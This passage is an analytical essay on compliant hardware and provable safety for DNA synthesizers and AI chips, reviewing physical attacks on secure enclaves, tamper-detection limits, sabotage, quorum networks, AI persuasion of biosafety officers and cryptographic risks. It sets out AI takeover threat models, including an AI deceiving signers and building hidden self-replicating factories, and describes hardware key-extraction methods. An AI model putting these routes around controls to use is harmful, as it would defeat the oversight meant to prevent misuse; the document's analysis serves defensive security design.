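Tegmark and Omohundro mention zeroization alongside two existing products, Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The Secure Enclave is a protected part of the main chip in Apple's phones and watches. SGX lets a program run in an enclave that even the computer's operating system can't read. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before storing it in main memory. It can also sign an attestation, a statement to a distant user that a particular program is running in a genuine enclave. AMD offers similar protection for whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical machine.

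These products resemble compliant hardware in what they do, but they have no mesh around the memory and do not erase anything when somebody opens the computer. Intel and AMD left many physical attacks out of their threat models and expected the data centre to keep intruders away from the machines. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with access to the machine needs little to break their protections.

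All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and carries every signal between processor and memory. They also exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The encrypted value C depends only on a fixed key K, the address a and the data m:

C = Encrypt(K, a, m)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted values are identical, so an observer can recognize repetitions. Old encrypted values also remain valid, so someone who puts one back can make the processor accept outdated data.

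Battering RAM exploits the second weakness on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built its interposer for less than 50 euros. The interposer behaves normally while the computer starts. According to The Hacker News (2025), flipping a switch then makes it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. This let the researchers corrupt or replay encrypted memory on both Intel and AMD machines. They say the attack leaves no trace and that maintenance staff at a data centre could carry it out.

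WireTap is a passive attack. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the device for it from second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports, and used it to extract the key that signs SGX attestations. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction takes up to 45 minutes.

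The same group then attacked newer servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, again spent less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Their method shows how a leak of repetitions becomes the loss of a key. To sign a message, the processor picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹ · (h + r·d)

where d is the private key and h is a number derived from the message. The calculation uses remainders modulo a fixed large prime. The signature consists of r and s, so anyone who learns k can solve the equation for the private key:

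d = r⁻¹ · (s·k − h)

The program handles k a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it picks an entry from a table of precomputed values. The attackers built a dictionary of what each entry looked like when encrypted. By watching which entries the program picked, they could read off k from a single signature without decrypting anything.

With the key stolen from a machine that had Intel's highest trust status, the attackers could sign attestations for programs running with no protection. They also made NVIDIA's attestation from one computer appear to come from another, which let them run AI workloads unprotected while a customer's checks still passed. They did this without breaking the GPU. The attack requires control of the operating system as well as the interposer, and Schneier writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it takes three minutes.

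### What the vendors did

Intel wrote in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies had stated this limit beforehand, so neither broke a promise. Chuang and colleagues blame the gap between that limit and how customers use the products. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a computer at home if it presents a valid attestation.

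The Future of Life Institute's demonstration of a leased AI model had the same gap. The customer had the machines, but the demonstration relied on SGX, whose threat model excludes customers who physically tamper with the hardware. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) acknowledged that specific hardware attacks still needed mitigation.

Existing processors still had no fix in 2026. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said it could not change the memory encryption with an update. Some networks now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors, which makes the data centre's guards part of the trusted computing base. In March 2026, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted another important SGX key from a Gemini Lake system. Intel (2026) replied that he had physical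 access to machines without the latest mitigations, and that he seemed to be extending research Intel had already dealt with.

Future processors could fix both weaknesses by encrypting data with a counter that changes with every write. SGX on personal computers used to protect up to 512 megabytes of memory against replay, but Intel gave that up to support a terabyte. An 8-byte counter for each of the roughly 17 billion 64-byte blocks in a terabyte would take up an eighth of the memory, and the processor would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the counters. This overhead would be negligible for a synthesizer with a few megabytes of memory. The designer could even keep all the memory inside the processor chip, where there is no socket for an interposer.

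### What a theorem of tamper detection would state

For provable security, Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that a device detects "*every* physically possible attack". They imagine sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and a precise contract for when the device warns other devices and when it deletes its secrets. IBM (2000) claimed only that the second model of its 4758 would keep its secrets "despite most foreseeable physical or logical attack".

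Write A for a class of attacks and B for the things that happen to a device in ordinary use. The theorem needs two parts:

- For every attack a in A, Alarm(a) + T_erase < Reach(a), where Alarm(a) is the time at which the device raises the alarm and Reach(a) is the time at which the attacker could read the key.
- For every event b in B, the device raises no alarm.

Without the second part, a device that erases its key as soon as it leaves the factory would satisfy the theorem. But the two parts can conflict. Suppose an attack and an ordinary event produce the same sensor readings until it is too late to erase the key. The device can respond only to its readings, so it must raise the alarm in both cases or in neither, and no design with those sensors satisfies both parts. A cold night in a delivery van and the first minutes of a freezing attack may be such a pair. Smith and Weingart noted that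 a device can't easily wait to see whether an attack succeeds before it responds, and they chose to treat such cold as an attack.

If A contains every physically possible attack, even the first part is unachievable. Some attacks do nothing to the device. For example, a sensor inside the case can't detect someone in the next room recording the device's radio emissions, so the designer has to prevent that leak by shielding. Physics also doesn't guarantee that reading a stored bit disturbs it. Quantum key distribution has such a guarantee because it sends single photons, but a memory cell may store a bit as a charge of several thousand electrons, which a sensitive enough instrument could measure with very little effect on it.

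A provable theorem would have to be limited to a smaller class of attacks, for example those using tools wider than 0.2 mm, cooling slower than 50 degrees per second, or radiation above the sensor's threshold. A laboratory can test each of these limits, and the buyer can decide whether the class is large enough. Smith and colleagues asked for the same kind of limit when they wanted the standard to include a maximum hole size. Someone would also have to prove or assume that the sensors meet their specifications.

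### False alarms and sabotage

Suppose there are 100,000 synthesizers, and that each year attackers open one of them and ordinary accidents make one in a thousand erase its keys. That gives 100 false alarms and one real one a year. A regulator who receives an alarm should therefore expect it to be false, but she can't restore the keys on that assumption, because the machine may be the one that somebody has opened, altered and closed again.

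Some IBM 4758 cards erased their secrets because customers stored the cards in the cold or removed the battery carelessly. Smith and Weingart concluded that nobody can reliably tell an intact device that has erased its secrets from one an attacker has rebuilt, because a dedicated attacker can see and copy everything that remains. They designed a way to revive erased cards, with a new certificate that would record the revival. IBM's support team decided not to offer it, so an owner whose card erased itself by accident had to buy another.

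A loss of 0.1% per year is tolerable for most equipment. Sabotage is more serious because it can hit many machines at once. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that destructive parts could allow denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users. They also expect such parts to make physical attacks less rewarding. That is true for a thief, who gets nothing, but a saboteur wants the machine disabled. Someone trying to stop vaccine research could just chill the synthesizers or break a few lines in their meshes, which is much easier than stealing a key. If a laboratory used a physical version of zeroization, a saboteur could also trigger it to destroy the laboratory's samples.

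Power is another weak point. If a battery keeps the key in memory, a long enough loss of power erases it. For AI chips, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) includes the option of a chip that destroys itself when its power runs out. Anyone could then destroy every such chip in a warehouse by cutting the electricity until the batteries were empty.

Designers can divide a key used only for signing among n devices so that any k of them can sign together, while fewer than k learn nothing useful. A thief then has to break into k devices to steal the key, and a saboteur has to disable n − k + 1 to prevent signing. Because these two numbers always add up to n + 1, a designer who wants more protection against both attacks has to buy more devices and put them in different places. With five devices, for example, k = 3 means that either attacker needs three,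 while k = 2 means that the saboteur needs four but the thief only two.

The biosafety office could protect its own signing key this way. But the synthesizer's key has to be in one particular machine, and if that machine erases it, the laboratory has to wait for a replacement.

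## Guarantees against AI adversaries that can act in the physical world

A thief who wants the synthesizer's key, a saboteur who chills the machine until it erases that key, and a hacker on another continent call for different defences. A security proof has to specify which of them it covers. Write A for the set of attacks that the adversary class can carry out. The claim to prove is

∀a ∈ A: Safe(a)

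A proof that covers a class A of attacks also covers every smaller class inside it, so adding an attack to A never makes the theorem easier to prove. The class also determines how much of the world engineers must model. If attackers can only send messages, engineers can describe the synthesizer as a program that receives bytes. If attackers can touch the machine, the description must include voltages and metal parts, and if they can talk to the staff, it must include people.

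### A ladder of attackers

In this table, each attacker also has the abilities in the rows above.

| What the attacker can do | How the signature rule can fail |
|---|---|
| Send data from a distance | A message exploits a software flaw, somebody forges a signature, or a hacker signs jobs from the biosafety office's computer |
| Run software that disturbs hardware | The chip stops behaving as its RTL describes, as with Rowhammer |
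| Hire or persuade people | A technician swaps bottles or wires a laptop to the valves, or the office signs a sequence it has misunderstood |
| Operate robots and laboratories | Robots do the technician's work, or make the DNA somewhere else |
| Control a factory | The chip has an extra circuit, or arrives with the attacker's public key |
| Do anything that physics allows | Every assumption about the machine and its surroundings can fail |

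A perfect controller doesn't protect the synthesizer from a hacker who takes over the office's computer. A separate signing device like Athalye's would stop the hacker from copying the private key, but it would still sign whatever the hacked computer sent it. AI is already good at finding ways into computers. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software and 18 real ones.

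The rows are ordered by the adversary's ability, not by the price of the attack. Paying a technician to swap two bottles is probably cheaper than finding a new way to flip bits in memory. A proof that covers exotic software attacks but not bribed staff may therefore leave out the attack an adversary would try first.

### The case for assuming the strongest attacker

Tegmark and Omohundro want protection against AI adversaries that can act in the physical world. They treat what language models could already do in 2023, such as writing code, designing molecules, planning attacks and deceiving people, as a lower bound on what a hostile AGI will be able to do. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark added that defenders facing a superintelligent adversary have to succeed in avoiding harm, not just try to.

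A clever attacker looks for whatever the proof left out. If the proof doesn't cover people tampering with the hardware, an attacker can hire someone to do it. AI abilities also change much faster than equipment does. A synthesizer that a laboratory buys today might still be running in 15 years, so its proof has to hold against the attackers of 2041, though they will be bound by the same laws of physics.

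Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device. The amount needn't be large. Melting a kilogram of steel takes about a megajoule, which a kettle uses in eight minutes. So no proof can promise that the synthesizer will survive everyone who obeys physics, and they aim to prevent takeover instead:

∀a ∈ A: Obeys(a) or Off(a)

After any attack, the device either still obeys its rule or no longer works. This is a sensible goal for a synthesizer, since a wrecked one can't make viruses, but a bad goal for the controller of a nuclear reactor's cooling pumps, because turning off the pumps could cause an accident. Designers sometimes have to choose what happens when a device stops working. For example, a destroyed lock should leave a pathogen freezer shut but a fire exit open.

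Even this goal cannot be met if A includes everything that physics allows. An attacker could smash the synthesizer's controller and build another machine from the valves and pumps. The controller would then be off, as the formula requires, but the attacker would still have a synthesizer.

### Networks of devices

Tegmark and Omohundro propose using many devices so that destroying some of them doesn't defeat the system. Each device would warn the others when its sensors detected an attack, and the remaining devices would keep enforcing the network's rules. They cite John von Neumann's 1952 lectures on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. For example, three copies of a circuit can calculate the same answer while a voting circuit takes the majority. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Von Neumann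 assumed random failures, and Tegmark and Omohundro ask for a similar theory that covers deliberate attacks.

Part of that theory has existed since about 1980, when Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out how computers can agree when some of them send conflicting messages. Imagine n devices that keep a list of trustworthy synthesizers. When one synthesizer raises an alarm, they vote on whether to remove it, and a decision takes effect once q devices have signed it. An attacker has captured f of the devices and destroyed d others. Two conditions must hold:

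- The remaining devices must be able to decide without the captured and destroyed ones, so q ≤ n − f − d.
- Two contradictory decisions must never both take effect. Any two groups of q devices share at least 2q − n members. If at least one shared member is uncaptured, it will refuse to sign both decisions. This requires 2q − n ≥ f + 1.

Together they give

n ≥ 3f + 2d + 1

A group of seven devices can therefore tolerate two being captured or three being destroyed. A captured device does more damage than a destroyed one, which is a good reason to build devices that erase their keys when someone breaks in.

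The calculation assumes that the attacker captures devices one at a time. If all seven have the same design, a flaw in one affects them all, and f jumps to seven. The network therefore needs devices from different designers and factories, preferably in different countries.

Communication is another weakness. If a synthesizer keeps working when it loses contact with the network, an attacker can cut its cable and open it unobserved. If it stops working, anyone can disable it by cutting the cable. It should probably stop, because delaying an experiment is less harmful than losing the machine to a thief. The network can cancel the machine's key and alert a guard, but it can't close a valve that somebody has already connected to a laptop.

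### People who hold valid keys

The easiest way to make a signature-checking machine produce something dangerous may be to persuade the biosafety office to sign it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI persuasion in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI moved ratings by about 14 points, while elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3.

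The researchers then asked whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These were volunteers giving opinions or small sums to a stranger, and persuading them is much easier than getting a trained officer to sign off on a dangerous sequence. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an attacker needs the officer to stay convinced only until she signs. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

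When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short as a debater's, sent at a debater's pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that a biosafety office could remove much of the AI's advantage by forbidding live chat and accepting requests only on a short form, although the officer would still face an AI as persuasive as a champion debater.

An attacker can also deceive people by impersonating someone they trust. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. Another method is to split a request into harmless-looking pieces. In 2023, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The signature rule applies to one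 sequence at a time, so it would not be violated if a biosafety office signed each fragment and somebody collected the pieces.

Requiring several signatures makes it harder for an AI to get approval by deception. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of deceiving any one officer, and the synthesizer needs signatures from three of five. If the officers' mistakes are independent, the AI succeeds about 0.9% of the time. But after 100 attempts, it has about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once, so the offices also have to limit attempts and tell each other about refusals. The mistakes may not be independent, because a forged safety report that convinces one officer will probably convince the next.

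Tegmark and Omohundro would reduce individuals' discretion by writing exact conditions for every permitted action into contracts. Somebody still has to write the conditions, and an attacker can try to deceive that person instead. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize a version of this problem, noting how good corporations have become at influencing their regulators. They write that no technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government.

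### Attackers who build their own machines

An AI that can't take over certified devices might build its own infrastructure instead. In the 2024 discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter said that if he were an AGI and wanted to take over, he would set up hidden infrastructure underground or off the planet, then use self-replicating factories to make whatever he needed. If each factory could copy itself every six months, one would become about a million in ten years, so the hidden site could start very small.

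Omohundro called the issue "potentially huge". He said he had designs for a safe final state, but they required every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure. He thought the period before then would be the most dangerous. He hoped networks of sensors could help. Each sensor would come with a proof that it transmits nothing unless it detects a specified situation, so rival countries might agree to place them on one another's territory. He said he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

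Governments don't want foreign cameras in their factories, and the sensors would address that objection. But placing one on every square kilometre of land would take about 149 million sensors, and they might still miss an underground site. A proof about a sensor covers what it does with its readings, but can't show that there is nothing outside its range.

AI systems can already direct some laboratory work. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory equipment. People still moved plates between machines, but they made none of the decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making proteins, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory then tested. Both projects took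 place in well-equipped laboratories with their owners' cooperation, so they are stronger evidence that an AI could use a laboratory than that it could secretly build one. A hidden site would still need a supply of chips, power and machine tools.

But the attacker may not need to build anything, because so many machines without safety rules already exist. Omohundro complained in the same discussion that many suppliers sell DNA synthesizers for a few thousand dollars with no control over what they make. If there were 100,000 synthesizers and regulators certified 99% of them, an attacker could still use any one of the remaining 1,000. If synthesizers last 15 years and every new one is certified from 2027, some uncertified ones will remain in use until around 2042. Regulators could shorten this period by controlling the chemicals that synthesizers consume, since old machines need the same supplies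 as new ones.

This objection doesn't apply equally to every device. A rule on one synthesizer does little good while an attacker can use another, and the same is true of drones and GPUs. But a nuclear warhead or a freezer of smallpox samples is dangerous in itself, so better controls on one help immediately, even if no other device has them.

### How far to trust the signatures

An attacker who can forge signatures doesn't need to deceive an officer or find an old machine. RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes still in use, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key.

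On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the AI model Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. Claude had adapted existing software to run on GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the computation at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs.

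Most RSA keys are longer. For the best general factoring method, the work needed for a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. That is about 900 GPU-years, or a month for 10,000 GPUs. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, so a synthesizer with a 2,048-bit RSA key is safe from this method.

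But an attacker can look for better methods. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) reports that researchers published a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper ways to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure.

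In December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in cryptography on which internet security depends. The companies don't consider these an immediate threat to the public. But the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so any security proof that assumed this mathematics was sound had a false premise from the start.

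Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers and isn't affected by these weaknesses. They plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the same move. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that buying equipment without such protection could "require costly hardware replacement". This matters for compliant hardware because a signature check built permanently into a chip is safe from remote tampering but can't be repaired remotely.

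Several of the new standards rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for attacking them whose running time grows much more slowly with key size than cryptographers had expected. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the result does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, reports that at the key sizes in use, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already impractical. The cryptographers encourage designers to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and to make each scheme easy to replace. A synthesizer could require two such signatures on every job, so that a forger would have to break both.

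Omohundro would rather avoid such assumptions. He objected in 2024 that mainstream cryptography might be vulnerable to powerful AI in unknown ways, while information-theoretic cryptography, which is secure however much computing power the attacker has, is rarely used in practice. He admitted that the information-theoretic kind is somewhat less convenient.

A simple version would suit the synthesizer well. The biosafety office and the machine share two random secret numbers, a and b, both smaller than the prime P = 2¹²⁷ − 1. To approve a job m, written as a number below P, the office sends it with the tag

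t = a·m + b (mod P)

where "mod P" means the remainder after division by P. An attacker who sees m and t learns nothing about a, because for every possible a there is exactly one b that fits. To get a different job m′ approved, the attacker needs a tag t′ for which

t′ − t = a·(m′ − m) (mod P)

For any t′ the attacker picks, this holds for only one value of a. The attacker's chance of success is therefore 1/P, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, regardless of computing power. An extension of the method handles longer jobs by splitting them into pieces. For a sequence of 30,000 letters, about the length of a coronavirus genome, the chance stays below 3 × 10⁻³⁶.

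Each job needs a fresh 32-byte pair of numbers, so a courier could bring enough for a million jobs on a 32-megabyte memory card. The synthesizer would then contain secrets that can approve jobs, whereas a public key is harmless if someone reads it. This is a modest drawback for this machine, because an intruder who can open the case and read the card could also connect the valves to a laptop. It would be worse for a GPU in a rival's data centre, whose owner has plenty of time to extract the numbers.

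Omohundro's preference therefore replaces an assumption about mathematics with one about physical secrecy. This is a good trade against attackers who can only send data, but a much less attractive one against attackers who can open the device.

### When a weaker guarantee is good enough

Nobody can prove that a device will withstand every agent that obeys physics, so every guarantee excludes some attackers. Excluding them is reasonable if something other than the device stops them. Suppose a proof and laboratory tests show that nobody with specified tools can take over a warhead's launch control in less than an hour, and armed guards can arrive in ten minutes. The guarantee depends on the guards, whom the military can drill and inspect. The same guarantee would give little protection to a device in an unguarded warehouse.

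Tegmark and Omohundro are right to ask that warheads and pathogen stores be protected against the strongest attackers that engineers can model. Warheads and pathogen stores are relatively few and dangerous in themselves, and their owners already pay for guards. It is also much better for a launch control to be destroyed than captured, provided that destroying it can't cause a launch.

For DNA synthesizers, it makes more sense to guarantee security against a weaker class of adversary. An attacker with robots and a laboratory could make DNA without the certified machine, so protecting the machine against such an attacker gains little. Installing a rule that stops hackers and a single dishonest employee on nearly every synthesizer would prevent more harm than a much stronger proof for a tenth of them.

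AI chips are the hardest case because their owner may be the attacker. A cloud company that accepts inspections could reasonably use chips whose guarantee doesn't cover attacks with laboratory equipment. A treaty between rival governments couldn't rely on those chips, since each side has laboratories and a motive to cheat. The treaty would need both inspectors and chips protected against physical attacks by their owners.

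Any exclusion should also have an expiry date. Governments already set such dates for cryptography. A US executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. A synthesizer's certificate could similarly state that it assumes attackers lack capable robots and that regulators must review this assumption in 2030. Someone who expects such robots sooner would set an earlier date or ask for protection against them now.
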